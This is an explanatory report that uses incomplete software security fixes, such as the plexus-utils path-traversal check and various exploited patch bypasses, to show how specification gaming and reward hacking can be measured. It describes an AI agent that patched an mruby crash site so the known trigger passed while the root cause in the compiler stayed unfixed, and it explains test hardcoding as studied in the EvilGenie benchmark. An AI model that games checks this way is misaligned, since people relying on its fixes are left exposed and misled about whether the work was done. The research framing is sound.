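# Incomplete security fixes as a model for measuring specification gaming

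## Fixing the reported input or fixing the flaw

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the software's security rules forbid, such as reading another user's files or running commands on someone else's machine. A fix, or patch, is a code change meant to remove the vulnerability. An incomplete fix leaves some way to reach it. Often the developer had a single input that triggered the flaw and wrote code that blocks that input but not others that also trigger it. Researchers who study AI systems see a similar result, which they call specification gaming, when they give a system a task and a test, and its work passes the test without completing the task. Software security has a long public record of incomplete fixes, in which anyone can read the original fix, the input that got past it and the repair that followed. That record is a reasonable place to learn what such failures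 look like and how to measure them.

### How developers learn of a flaw and check a fix

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes the usual process. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it to the company or project behind the software, or to a coordinator if necessary. An analyst confirms that the report is accurate and ranks it against other reports. Work then starts on a remedy, ideally a patch. A disclosed vulnerability usually has a public identifier, its CVE.

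The analyst's job is much easier if the report comes with a trigger, an input that exposes the vulnerability (also called a "proof of concept", or PoC, or a "proof of vulnerability", or PoV). A trigger might be a malformed image, an archive or a network message. For memory errors, developers usually run it on a test version of the program with a built-in sanitizer, a tool that reports such errors when they happen. The sanitizer's report includes the crash stack, which lists the functions in progress when the program failed. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger as narrower than the finding behind it, because it demonstrates one path through the program in one environment, but also stronger, because anyone can replay it before and after a patch and compare the results.

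Some projects have automated nearly all of this. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source programs by fuzzing, or running them on many automatically generated inputs to find failures. According to Google's documentation, a system called ClusterFuzz finds a bug, files an issue and notifies the project's owners. Once a developer has fixed the bug, ClusterFuzz verifies the fix and closes the issue. If ClusterFuzz often encounters a crash but has no input that reliably reproduces it, and developers cannot reproduce it either, Google's *Fixing a bug* recommends a speculative fix based on the crash stack. ClusterFuzz then marks the bug "Verified" based on the symptom alone, when that crash stack stops appearing frequently.

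Research on automated repair relies on much the same check. *PatchIsland* (2026) lists three customary steps: compile the patched program, try to reproduce the vulnerability, and run the project's own tests to see whether the program still works. A patch that passes all three is called only "plausible", because it may only suppress the symptom, for instance by deleting an important function. In the simplest version described in *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, the tester runs the exploit against the rebuilt program and accepts the patch if the exploit fails.

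Rerunning the trigger became the usual check because testers already have the trigger, a machine can run it, and the result needs little interpretation. The main alternative is for an expert to find the root cause, the mistake in the code that makes the failure possible, and judge whether the patch corrects it. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, consider that judgment usually reliable but too laborious for the present backlog of vulnerabilities. Testers also cannot rely on comparing a patch with the developers' own, because even developers who know the code well often fix symptoms. Scoring a patch against the root cause requires finding that cause first, and Wang and colleagues regard finding it automatically as an open research problem.

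Rerunning the trigger is easy and can show that a patch has failed, but it cannot show that the patch is correct, because the flaw may still be reachable by another path through the program. Passing the project's own tests does not show this either, because those tests are meant to check the program's ordinary functions, and they do even that imperfectly. *DeepDiff* (2026) gives an example of a wrong patch that built without errors, passed the developers' tests and no longer crashed on the trigger, but changed what the program did with harmless inputs. Tests may miss such a change because they never run the patched code, or because they run it without checking the behaviour that the patch altered.

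### The plexus-utils fixes of 2016 and 2025

plexus-utils is a library of general-purpose code that programmers use throughout the ecosystem around Maven, a tool for building Java software. One part of it, a class named Expand, unpacks archives. Each file in an archive has a name, and the name can contain steps that lead up and out of the current directory. Expand combined the name with the target directory, where the user wanted the contents to go, and wrote the file wherever the combined path led. Whoever made the archive could therefore place files outside the target. Security researchers call this kind of flaw path traversal, and "zip slip" when it happens during unpacking.

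Weimer (2013) reported the missing protection in April 2013 in *plexus-utils*, an entry in the bug tracker of the software company Red Hat. Weimer suggested removing the class, since it had no test case and seemed to have no users left. Two years later, a packager for the Fedora operating system classed the report as a feature request and forwarded it to the library's developers. By May 2016, they had released version 3.0.24 with a fix.

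The 2016 fix added a check right after Expand works out a file's destination. With this check, the program wrote a file only if its full path began with the full path of the target directory. This stops the reported attack. It also stops names that climb further up the directory tree, because those lead to paths that do not begin with the target's path.

The code tested whether one path began with the other by comparing them character by character, but the target's path did not end in a separator, the slash that marks where a directory's name stops. If the target directory is called "reports", the path of a neighbouring directory called "reports-old" begins with the same characters. A file bound for "reports-old" would therefore pass the check, even though that directory lies outside the one the check was meant to protect. Iranmanesh and colleagues, who use the case to introduce their study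 of automated repair, observe that the developers had understood the weakness and found the right place in the code, even though their check was slightly wrong.

The gap lasted more than nine years. Meanwhile, the original flaw received a CVE, and GitLab's *CVE-2022-4244* (2023), an advisory from the code-hosting company, recommended upgrading to version 3.0.24 or above. Anyone who followed that advice in 2023 installed a version that still had the gap. openSUSE's *File plexus-utils-CVE-2025-67030.patch of Package plexus-utils* (2025), a Linux distribution's copy of the eventual repair, is dated 9 November 2025 and credits GitHub's Copilot coding agent and a human maintainer. The new code converts both paths to a standard form, then requires the file's path either to equal the target's path or to begin with it plus a separator. The separator prevents "reports-old" from matching "reports",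 while files that belong inside the target still get through.

The 2025 change also added a file of four tests for the class. Three try to write outside the target directory, one through a parent directory, one with an absolute path, and one into a neighbouring directory with a similar name. The fourth unpacks an ordinary archive and checks that the file ends up in the right place. The remaining gap got its own CVE on 25 March 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. GitLab's advisory rates the original flaw at 7.5, though the two entries describe the possible consequences differently.

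A fix can stop the attack its author saw without repairing the boundary that the attack crossed, as the 2016 fix did. Rerunning the reported archive would have shown that the attack was blocked, but not that the boundary was still open. Finding that out required an input that had played no part in writing the fix. Security researchers call such an input a variant if it arises from the same underlying mistake as the known trigger, though they also use the word for a closely related flaw. A variant that still works after the fix is a bypass.

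Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, written for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, similarly distinguishes correct patches from comprehensive ones. A correct patch prevents all exploitation of the vulnerability. A comprehensive patch applies the correction everywhere the code needs it, covering all the variants. Stone counts a patch as complete only if it is both. By these definitions the 2016 fix was not even correct, because the same flaw in the same function remained exploitable. Stone also reported that vendors often block only the path used in the sample exploit. The researchers who report bugs, according to Stone, often do not follow up on how the patch works, so the person who understands the attack best may never examine the fix.

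### When the crash is far from the mistake

The 2016 fix at least changed the right part of the program. A trigger can also lead a fixer to the wrong part, because it shows where the program failed, which may be far from the root cause. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example from mruby, a small implementation of the programming language Ruby. The mruby developers had already fixed the flaw (CVE-2022-1276).

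mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates the program into simple instructions, and a component called the virtual machine carries them out. When a function call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler lays them out side by side. When it has 15 or more, the compiler has to pack them into an array, a single container, and pass that along. In one kind of assignment, two additional values take up argument slots, so packing needs to start at 13 ordinary arguments. The compiler's condition had 14. A call with 13 ordinary arguments and the two additional values therefore reached the virtual machine unpacked. The virtual machine counted 15, treated the first value as the address of an array, and read memory outside the permitted bounds. The sanitizer's report pointed to the virtual machine, where the bad read took place. The wrong number was in the compiler.

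The developers corrected the compiler's condition. An AI agent that had to fix the same flaw instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, which involved an assignment to part of a string. But several routines in the virtual machine read arguments, and the agent had guarded only one of them, so a similar assignment to part of an array still caused the illegal read. Also, if the first argument was itself an array, it passed the new check, and the program unpacked it as though it were the whole list of arguments and computed a wrong result without crashing.

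The agent's patch is a superficial fix because it blocks the known trigger or its symptom without correcting the root cause. The incomplete 2016 plexus-utils fix is harder to classify because it targeted the right mistake but fell short by one character. A check that only reruns the trigger would accept both fixes.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means satisfying the stated measure of a task without achieving its purpose. When the measure is a training reward or a test score, researchers usually call it reward hacking. Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a function that decides whether a number is prime, and provides three tests: 7 is prime, 10 is not, and 13 is. The agent could write a function that looks up its input in a list of those three numbers and returns the stored answer. This function would pass every test but could not determine whether 11 is prime.

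Programmers call this hardcoding, and *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, treats it as a clear case. The benchmark gives an agent a problem statement, a file of test cases and a script that runs the agent's program on them. It also withholds a random 30% of the original test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent they exist. A program that only stores the visible answers will probably fail the withheld tests.

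This arrangement matches a security fix quite closely. The known trigger corresponds to the visible test, since the fixer can see it, run it and stop once the result is right. A variant corresponds to a withheld test if the fixer has not seen it, and a variant that testers withhold and use only for scoring is called a held-out trigger. Fixing the root cause corresponds to doing the intended task. A function that really tests for primes handles 7 and 11 by the same reasoning, and correcting the compiler condition in mruby removes both the string crash and the array crash. The agent's check at the crash site is more like the list of stored answers, because it handles the known case without fixing the general problem.

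Iranmanesh and colleagues attribute the weakness of the usual check to repair systems using the same trigger both to construct a patch and to decide whether it succeeded. Program repair researchers have long called the result overfitting, where a repair suits the tests that guided it and little else. When an AI agent is told to make a crashing input stop crashing, that input is literally the visible test.

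The correspondence is in the outcomes, though, and not necessarily in the motives. An incomplete fix can be an honest mistake, and the 2016 plexus-utils fix looks very much like one. Iranmanesh and colleagues found the same comparison without a separator in other projects' official fixes, which suggests that competent programmers easily make this mistake. In programming tasks, too, Gabor and colleagues saw legitimate solutions pass every visible test and then fail a withheld one because the program was too slow or missed an unusual case. They therefore treat that pattern as potential reward hacking, and count it as reward hacking only after a human reviewer has read the code.

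## How often security fixes prove incomplete, counted from public records

The plexus-utils fix is a single case, so it can't show how common incomplete fixes are. Several groups have tried to count them, with estimates ranging from about 0.2% to about 10% of fixes. Most of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as incomplete and which total they divided by.

Most of the counts start from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue that adds details to each CVE, including links to patches. For open-source software, such a link usually leads to a commit, a recorded change to a project's code. Testing thousands of old fixes against new triggers would take an enormous amount of work, so researchers generally look for a second repair of the same flaw and then try to work out whether developers made it because the first was incomplete.

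### Second patches under the same CVE

Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, collected all 25,113 CVEs up to May 2025 whose NVD entries link to an open-source patch. Of these, 1,646 have more than one linked patch, with an average of 2.55. Three security researchers each read the same 100 cases and agreed on a list of reasons for the extra patches. Each then classified all 1,646 cases, and they discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

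| Reason for several patches | CVEs |
|---|---|
| The flaw exists in several branches or projects, and each needs its own patch | 830 |
| The flaw exists in several places within one branch | 30 |
| A temporary workaround came first, then a full fix | 16 |
| Documentation, tests or similar changes accompany the fix | 128 |
| The first fix was incomplete | 641 |
| The first fix introduced a new bug | 119 |

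A CVE can fit more than one row, so the rows add up to more than 1,646.

About half of the cases come from ordinary maintenance. One project supported versions 4 and 5 of its program, so its developers fixed version 5 and then adapted the fix to version 4, where the code was laid out differently, and neither patch was defective. ImageMagick, an image-processing program that also supports several versions, has one CVE with multiple patches for every 3.2 fixes, while the Linux kernel has one for every 17.8. This difference probably reflects the number of versions each project supports more than the quality of its fixes.

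The 641 incomplete first fixes are 39% of the CVEs with several patches, but only 2.6% of all 25,113 CVEs. The right figure for the chance that a fix turns out incomplete is 2.6%, and using 39% instead would overstate that chance by a factor of about fifteen. The 39% figure applies only to flaws already known to have needed several patches, and measures how often an incomplete first fix was the reason.

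The 2.6% also depends on how Qi and colleagues defined "incomplete". They put 30 cases with flaws in several places within one branch into a separate category, although they explain that many of these arise because a report describes one attack path, the developers patch that path, and someone later finds others. If an incomplete fix is one that leaves some way to reach the vulnerability, at least some of these cases qualify. Adding all 30 would raise the share only to 2.7%. Adding the 830 cases that span branches or projects would raise it to nearly 6%. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), a study of the Linux kernel, uses the term even more broadly, for any fix that took more than one patch. It then separates out "incorrect" fixes, whose first patch failed to cure the flaw or created new defects. In the broadest sense, all 1,646 cases, or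 6.6%, would count as incomplete.

Many of the 641 gaps were also short. Qi and colleagues give the time between the first and last patch for 518 of them. Of these, 336 lasted less than a day, 145 up to a month, 33 up to about a year, and four longer. In some of the shortest cases, the developers may have noticed a slip before many people had installed the first patch. The 182 gaps that lasted more than a day are 0.7% of all the CVEs in the collection.

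### Later repairs in a project's own history

The NVD's list of patches can be out of date because its analysts rarely revisit an entry after publishing it. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) took 3,094 CVEs from the NVD in December 2016, with 4,080 commits in 682 open-source projects. The NVD alone listed several commits in one project for 11.5% of the CVEs. To find commits the NVD had missed, Li and Paxson searched each project's history for messages that mentioned the CVE or the identifier of the original fix. This raised the share of CVEs with several commits to 22.0% (682 CVEs).

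In 242 of these, developers had made all the commits within 24 hours, so Li and Paxson treated each as a single fix delivered in pieces and set it aside. They then read a random sample of 50 from the remaining 440. In 26, the first fix had not fully closed the vulnerability. In 17, it had introduced new errors, and four cases had both problems. If the same share of all 440 (52%) were incomplete, that would be about 229 CVEs, or 7% of the whole collection. With a sample of only 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5% to 9%.

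Incomplete fixes in this sample took a median of 181.5 days to be repaired, while most repairs in Qi and colleagues' data came within a day. Applying Li and Paxson's 24-hour rule to Qi and colleagues' data would lower the share of fixes counted as incomplete to between 0.7% and 1.2%, depending on how long the untimed cases took. The search through project histories probably explains much of the remaining difference, since a repair that comes months later is less likely to be added to the NVD entry. The two collections also cover different years, and it is hard to say how much that matters.

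Later accounts of Li and Paxson's result change it. *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches* (Woo, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives it as 43 unreliable patches out of 4,000, which would be about 1%. But 43 is the sum of the 26 incomplete and 17 error-introducing cases, so it counts the four cases that were both twice. Li and Paxson had also read the fixes for only 50 CVEs, not 4,000 patches. *Understanding the Validity of Real-world Security Patches* (Zaman, 2024), a master's thesis that also covers 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects, puts 15.5% in an "unreliable" group and calls 4.15% of patches incorrect. Zaman describes the unreliable group as vulnerabilities that persisted for a long time before they were "actually" fixed, which may not be the same as having an incomplete first patch.

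Woo and colleagues' own count is larger and mostly automatic. They took 8,100 security patches from the NVD as of March 2023, in seven programming languages. To learn what follow-up repairs look like, they first searched for CVE descriptions containing the phrase "incomplete fix for CVE", which explicitly link a second flaw to an earlier fix. This produced 488 pairs, of which 236 had code available for both patches. In 72% of those, the second patch changed lines that the first had changed in the same function. Woo and colleagues then searched the history after each of the 8,100 patches for the same pattern. After checking the matches by hand and excluding the pairs they already knew about, they counted 476 patches, or 5.9%, that a later commit had revised.

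The 5.9% may include patches whose lines were later rewritten only to tidy them or fix a compilation error, so it is not quite a share of incomplete security fixes. When Woo and colleagues kept only the later commits that seemed to concern security, 239 of the original patches remained, or 3.0%. This filter is still loose, because a commit could pass it by having the word "fix" or "bug" in its message. Only 72 of the 557 later commits named the original CVE or commit. In one example that Woo and colleagues discuss, the first patch added a missing length check to prevent an overflow, and the later one fixed a memory leak, which did not mean that the overflow was still reachable.

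The method also undercounts, because it finds a repair only if the repair touches the same lines. It would miss about 28% of the kind of pairs that Woo and colleagues started from. Three projects, the Linux kernel, rdesktop and ImageMagick, account for 332 of the 476 patches, and more than 90% came from projects in C or C++. The 3.0% is therefore a fairly rough figure and a poor guide to software written in other languages.

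Before these studies, software engineers had counted failed fixes for bugs in general. Li and Paxson report that Gu and colleagues (2010) judged 9% of bug fixes in three Java projects to be bad, and that Yin and colleagues (2011) found problems in 15% to 25% of fixes in several Linux-based systems. Park and colleagues (2012) found that over a quarter of the bugs they studied in three open-source projects needed more than one patch. The figures for security fixes are mostly lower, but Li and Paxson decline to conclude that security fixes are more reliable, because their method tends to undercount failed fixes.

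### Rerunning the known trigger

In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) ran exploits against patched software instead of looking for second patches. They collected vulnerabilities in packages from npm, the main source of reusable JavaScript code, and wrote or adapted a working exploit for each. They had a candidate patched version for 947 of the vulnerabilities. The exploit failed against 812 of these versions and still worked against 94, or 10.4% of the 906 they could test. The other 41 would not install or were no longer available.

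This looks like the highest failure rate in the public record, but part of it may be due to clerical errors. An advisory, the public notice of a vulnerability and the versions it affects, may name the wrong version as the fixed one. To check, Afonso and colleagues reran the 94 exploits on the newest release of each package. The exploit still worked in two packages, one with more than 980,000 weekly downloads and the other with more than 500,000, although every advisory listed the newest release as safe. In the other packages, the original failure could have come from either a wrong version number or a bad fix that someone later repaired.

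Afonso and colleagues also acknowledge that a patch may pass their check and still leave variants open, as the 2016 plexus-utils fix did. So the 10.4% probably includes some sound fixes, and some of the 812 successes are probably incomplete.

### Advisories that report a broken fix

In October 2026, the security company Terra Security published a count of security fixes that were later publicly reported as incomplete. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had seen many broken fixes over the previous year and worried that the cases his team happened to see were unrepresentative. According to Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, the team therefore searched every published CVE record and every GitHub-reviewed advisory for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or possible to bypass. Terra found that the rate was low and steady until 2026, when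 the share for open-source fixes on GitHub rose about eightfold.

Antipov (2026), in *Linux чинят, а дыр становится больше*, a report on a Russian security news site, says that about 0.2% of the fixes in GitHub advisories drew a new warning of incompleteness within 90 days in 2019–2025, compared with 2.3% in 2026. Antipov notes that these percentages imply a roughly elevenfold rise and attributes the mismatch to method and the original data. Rounding alone does not seem to explain it, since the rise would still be about ninefold if the earlier share were 0.25%, the most that could round to 0.2%.

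Markovic and Antipov give shares and ratios but not the number of fixes behind them. This is a weakness because a few very active projects could account for much of the rise. Afonso and colleagues found this problem in their npm data. They counted new advisories that concerned the same package and type of flaw as an earlier one, after a patch had blocked the earlier exploit. These repeats made up at most 10% of each year's advisories through 2024, 14% in 2025, and 45% (125 of 278) in the first seven months of 2026. But 50 of the 125 came from a single package, the AI agent OpenClaw. Without it, the 2026 share was 34%.

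The npm figures support Terra's finding that something changed in 2026, since the increase is still large when OpenClaw is excluded. They do not show that more fixes were incomplete, because two advisories can involve the same type of flaw in unrelated parts of a package. The median gap between a repeat and the advisory before it was 11 days in AI agents and tools and 2.8 years in other libraries. Most of the repeats that followed longer gaps were published between February and May 2026, when researchers may have been working back through well-known libraries.

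Terra's figures do not show what caused the jump, because at least three explanations would each raise the number of reports. Developers may have written worse fixes, perhaps with AI help or under pressure from a growing number of reports. More people and programs may have checked the fixes. Or researchers may have become readier to say in an advisory that an earlier fix had failed. AI is an obvious candidate for the cause, since *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'* (Kobie, 2026) places the jump in the spring, around the time that Anthropic and OpenAI announced models with strong security skills. However, those models were released later and only to approved partners, and Terra did not directly blame AI for the jump.

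Terra also compared fixes for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used with fixes for other flaws from the same vendors. It took the first group from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. Researchers later reported fixes for those flaws as broken about four times as often as fixes for the others. According to Markovic, Yomtov thinks this is because more people study the patch for an exploited flaw, so more people find what it missed. Exploited flaws may also be harder to fix, or vendors may patch them in more of a hurry. Comparing flaws from the same vendor does not rule out either possibility.

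The type of flaw also matters. Antipov gives figures for two types that developers often try to stop with a list of forbidden inputs. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact an address of the attacker's choosing, appears 4.6 times as often among the broken fixes as among all CVEs. For prototype pollution, in which an attacker changes properties that a JavaScript program's objects share, the factor is 11. In March 2026, the developers of the webmail program Roundcube blocked links to private addresses, but their check missed other ways of writing the same address. The remaining gaps led to three more CVEs, the last in August.

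### Why the figures differ

The counts differ in what they accept as evidence of failure as well as in their denominators.

| Count | Evidence that a fix failed | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | The NVD lists a later patch under the same CVE, and reviewers judged the first incomplete | 25,113 CVEs | 2.6% |
| Li and Paxson | A later commit names the CVE or the first fix, at least one commit came over 24 hours after the first, and reviewers judged the first incomplete | 3,094 CVEs | About 7%, from a sample of 50 |
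| Woo and colleagues | A later commit changes the same lines and seems to concern security | 8,100 patches | 3.0% |
| Afonso and colleagues | The known exploit still works | 906 patched versions | 10.4% |
| Terra, in Antipov's account | A new advisory within 90 days reports the fix as incomplete | Fixes in GitHub advisories | 0.2% in 2019–2025, 2.3% in 2026 |

The count of incomplete fixes depends heavily on where developers record the second repair. In 2018, the developers of Electron, a tool for building desktop applications, tried to block dangerous links with a list of forbidden terms, but the check mishandled upper and lower case. They gave the second repair its own CVE. Anyone who looks for several patches under one CVE, as Qi and colleagues did, would see two CVEs with one patch each and miss the incomplete fix. They would also miss the one in plexus-utils, where the gap that remained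 after 2016 received a new CVE.

Terra's approach can find such pairs only if someone links them in writing. In February 2026, Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows Shell, and in April it patched a bypass of that fix under a new CVE. Markovic notes that the advisory for the second flaw does not mention the first. A search for advisories that describe an earlier fix as incomplete would miss this case unless another source linked the two flaws.

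Other developers repair the gap without publishing anything about it. Developers of the database PostgreSQL fixed a set of overflows in 2014. In 2020 they found that very long inputs could still overflow the repaired code, and they added another check. Woo and colleagues found the second repair in the code history but not in the public vulnerability databases. When they examined Greenplum, a database that incorporates PostgreSQL code, it still had only the first repair. Greenplum's developers updated it after Woo and colleagues contacted them. Only 12.7% of the later commits that seemed to concern security appeared in the public databases. The percentage for all follow-up repairs would be a little higher, because Woo and colleagues had already removed the pairs that CVE descriptions explicitly linked.

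Project maintainers do not always want to correct vulnerability records. When Woo and colleagues asked for missing fixes to be added to CVE entries, most teams refused, some because the latest version was already safe. Qi and colleagues quote one maintainer who declined to correct a wrong link: "I only care about fixing problems, I don't care much about the bookkeeping." That priority is reasonable for a maintainer, but it makes the records less useful for counting incomplete fixes.

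The rules for assigning CVEs have changed too. Among CVEs with several patches, Qi and colleagues found none issued after 2020 in which the first patch had introduced a new vulnerability. They connect this with rules that put more emphasis on giving new flaws new identifiers. If they are right, first patches may still be introducing vulnerabilities that this kind of count misses because they get separate CVEs.

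Waiting time also has a large effect. Terra's 90-day limit makes the comparison between 2026 and earlier years fairer, because older fixes do not get extra time to fail, but it leaves out many failures. In Li and Paxson's sample, half of the incomplete fixes took more than 181 days to repair. Woo and colleagues found a median of 64 days and an average of 168. A 90-day share will therefore be well below the share of fixes that ever prove incomplete.

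Some percentages in the same reports don't measure how often fixes are incomplete. Antipov writes that 3.2% of Linux kernel vulnerabilities arose in code that developers had added to fix another vulnerability. This is a share of vulnerabilities, not of fixes, and it counts new flaws rather than old ones left open.

### Why the range is closer to a floor

Studies that looked for a later repair suggest that roughly 2.6% to 7% of fixes for publicly recorded flaws in open-source software are incomplete. Terra's shares are not directly comparable because of the 90-day limit, and Afonso and colleagues' 10.4% includes wrong version numbers as well as failed fixes. All of these counts mostly exclude commercial software with private code, because researchers cannot read its patches in a public repository.

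Some errors make the range too high. More than half of the timed cases in Qi and colleagues' data were closed within a day, and few users can have depended on those first patches for long. Other errors make the range too low, because the three studies behind it can count a gap only after someone has noticed it, repaired it and left a trace that connects the two repairs. Even if all three had included the 2016 plexus-utils fix, they would have counted it as complete, because the last data collection ended in May 2025 and the gap was repaired that November. Gaps in more recent fixes have had even less time to be found and repaired.

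The effect of attention also suggests that many gaps in fixes go unnoticed. If Yomtov is right about why fixes for exploited flaws are recorded as incomplete more often, then fixes for ordinary flaws have a lower recorded rate partly because fewer people examine them. The 2026 rise on GitHub would fit the same explanation, in which case the 0.2% rate in earlier years mainly reflected how rarely people checked.

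A program could count the unreported gaps in old patches only if it could reliably tell vulnerable code from safe code. Qi and colleagues tested seven machine-learning models on this task, using code from just before and just after the final patch in known cases of incomplete repair. All seven were right less than half the time, while always answering "vulnerable" would have been right 57% of the time. The models often gave the same answer for a function before the first patch, between the patches and after the last one. Qi and colleagues left out general-purpose large language models, which might have seen the public fixes in training, so the result does not show how well current AI systems would do.

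Private test records give some idea of what direct checking can find. AppSec Labs' *We checked 1,237 fixes. One in four was not fixed* reports what happened when the security firm reran its original attacks on repairs that clients asked it to confirm. Of the 1,159 fixes that got a definite verdict between October 2021 and August 2026, 307, or 26.5%, had failed or only partly worked, even after any repeated attempts. The firm says that the most common partial fix closed the place shown in the report but left the same mistake open in a neighbouring one. These results need a good deal of caution because they come from a marketing page about the firm's own clients, who chose which repairs to send back and returned only a quarter of the flaws the firm had reported to them. They cannot replace the missing public figure, but the clients believed that these repairs were finished, and without a retest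 most of the failures would probably not have appeared in any count.

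## Bypassed patches in real attacks and why the first fix failed

Some incomplete fixes are well documented because attackers exploited what the fix had missed. Researchers usually analyze such an attack and compare it with the earlier patch. Their write-ups show how little the attackers had to change, and often what the developers got wrong.

### Google's reviews of exploited flaws

Google publishes yearly reviews of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. For 2020 and 2022, it also reported how many were variants of known flaws. Stone identified 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 as variants, or 25%. A mid-year review by Stone (2022) found at least 9 variants among the first 18 zero-days of 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reported 17 of 41 for the full year, or 41%. The full-year count includes the mid-year one, so the series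 has only two points, and with so few cases the rise between them could easily be chance.

Google gives four possible reasons for the rise, if it is real. Researchers may have become better at recognising variants, or at catching attacks that use them. Attackers may be using more variants, or vendors may be fixing flaws less thoroughly. Only the last reason would mean that fixes had become worse. Google thinks the rise probably has a combination of these causes.

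Attackers sometimes needed to do little new work. Over two years, they exploited four closely related flaws in JScript, Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine. The engine's garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, failed to track certain variables that were still in use. Microsoft's patch for the flaw discovered in September 2019 did not stop the known trigger. A new patch in November blocked that trigger and a variant that reached the same mistake through a different function. By January 2020, attackers were using another variant, which differed from the September trigger only in naming the function's arguments. Google attributes all four attacks to the same group, which used the same exploitation method each time.

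A Windows component that prints documents for 32-bit programs accepted messages that let an attacker control what it copied in memory and where the copy went. Attackers exploited this flaw through one type of message and later, in 2020, through another. Microsoft's June 2020 patch replaced the memory addresses in the messages with offsets, or distances from a starting point. Attackers could still control the location by changing the offset, because the component did not check that the location was inside the message. Microsoft received a proof of concept for the remaining flaw in September and released a fuller patch that included the check in January 2021.

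Google's more recent reviews are less useful here. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) reports 97 zero-days in 2023, but its main findings do not include the share that were variants. It also combines Google's records with those of Mandiant, a security firm Google had bought, which raised the 2022 count from 41 to 62. If the larger count includes the original 41 and none of the added flaws was a variant, the 2022 variant share falls from 41% to 27%. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days in 2025 and does not give a variant share either.

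Other evidence for 2025 is limited. CyberScoop reports on the security firm VulnCheck's list of that year's most routinely targeted flaws, in which two of the top ten were variants of flaws already disclosed. The list ranks flaws by how widely attackers used them, so it isn't comparable with Google's zero-day counts.

### The Zero Day Initiative's estimate

The security company Trend Micro runs the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys vulnerability reports from independent researchers and passes them to vendors. Dustin Childs of ZDI told Hurley (2022) that 10% to 20% of the flaws it was buying resulted from faulty or incomplete patches, and that patch quality had declined over the previous couple of years. His estimate is a wide range given in an interview, with no published data behind it.

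ZDI normally gives vendors 120 days before it publishes a flaw. Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, announced shorter deadlines for flaws that a failed patch had left open or created: 30 days for most critical flaws that attackers were using or seemed likely to use, 60 days for serious flaws where the patch gave some protection, and 90 days for the rest. Gorenc also promised to track failed patches more closely, but gave no percentage.

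The share of failed patches among ZDI's purchases depends on what researchers choose to examine and sell. In TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative seeing an increase in failed patches* (2022), Gorenc said that researchers sometimes offered a bypass within hours of a patch. If many of them examine new patches first, that share will be large even if most patches are sound.

### Why the share of attacks is not the share of failed patches

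Google's 41% is the share of detected zero-days that were variants. The patch failure rate is a share of all patches, which are far more numerous. Suppose vendors release 20,000 patches in a year and 600 of them leave a gap. Attackers exploit 40 zero-days, 16 of them through those gaps. Then 40% of the zero-days are variants, although only 3% of the patches had a gap and attackers bypassed fewer than 0.1% of them. The 40% would be the same if 300 or 3,000 patches had gaps, as long as attackers used the same 16.

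Attackers also have good reasons to prefer variants, which raises the share. The group behind the JScript attacks could reuse most of its earlier work. Even attackers who are new to a flaw can learn where it was from the code a patch changes. Yomtov, the researcher behind Terra's count of broken fixes, told Kobie that security fixes are "both bug closers and maps". Google's figures are good evidence that attackers benefit from incomplete fixes, but they can't replace the rates from public records, which are mostly between about 2.6% and 7%.

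Some of Google's variants do not involve a failed patch. For example, Apple and Microsoft had each built on the same font code from Adobe more than 20 years earlier. In 2014, someone reported to Microsoft that its version mishandled negative numbers, and in 2020 attackers exploited a very similar mistake in Apple's version. Stone lists Apple's bug as a variant but doubts that anyone would have expected Apple to pick up Microsoft's fix.

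### A complete fix that developers later undid

Two of the 17 variants in 2022 came from fixes that had once worked. In a separate post, Stone (2022) traced one through the history of WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. The flaw let a web page make WebKit free part of its record of visited pages while other code was still using it.

WebKit normally prevents this by counting how many parts of the program are using an object and freeing it only when the count reaches zero, but some code used the record without adding to the count. In 2013, the developers corrected this along every path, including one that the reported trigger did not use, and added a test and some extra protection. In December 2016, another developer tidied the code and removed the counting from one of those paths. That commit changed 95 files, adding more than 1,300 lines and deleting about as many, and Stone thinks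 it unrealistic to expect reviewers to have understood how every change affected security. The flaw stayed in WebKit for five years, until Apple fixed it again in January 2022 after attackers had exploited it.

The 2013 fix was complete, so counting this case as an incomplete fix would be wrong. Even a very thorough test in 2013 would rightly have passed it. The test that the developers left behind did not help later, because the bug was reopened through a different path from the one in the original report. When Stone ran the test's trigger on the vulnerable version, nothing crashed, because the trigger used the original path, which the extra protection from 2013 still covered.

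### Three patches from 2026

The Roundcube fix from March 2026, which took three more CVEs to complete, shows how a reasonable rule can fail. The developers wanted to keep attackers from using the mail server to reach its private network. Markovic reports that their check missed alternative ways of writing a private address and ordinary domain names that resolve to one, which can't be recognized from the name alone.

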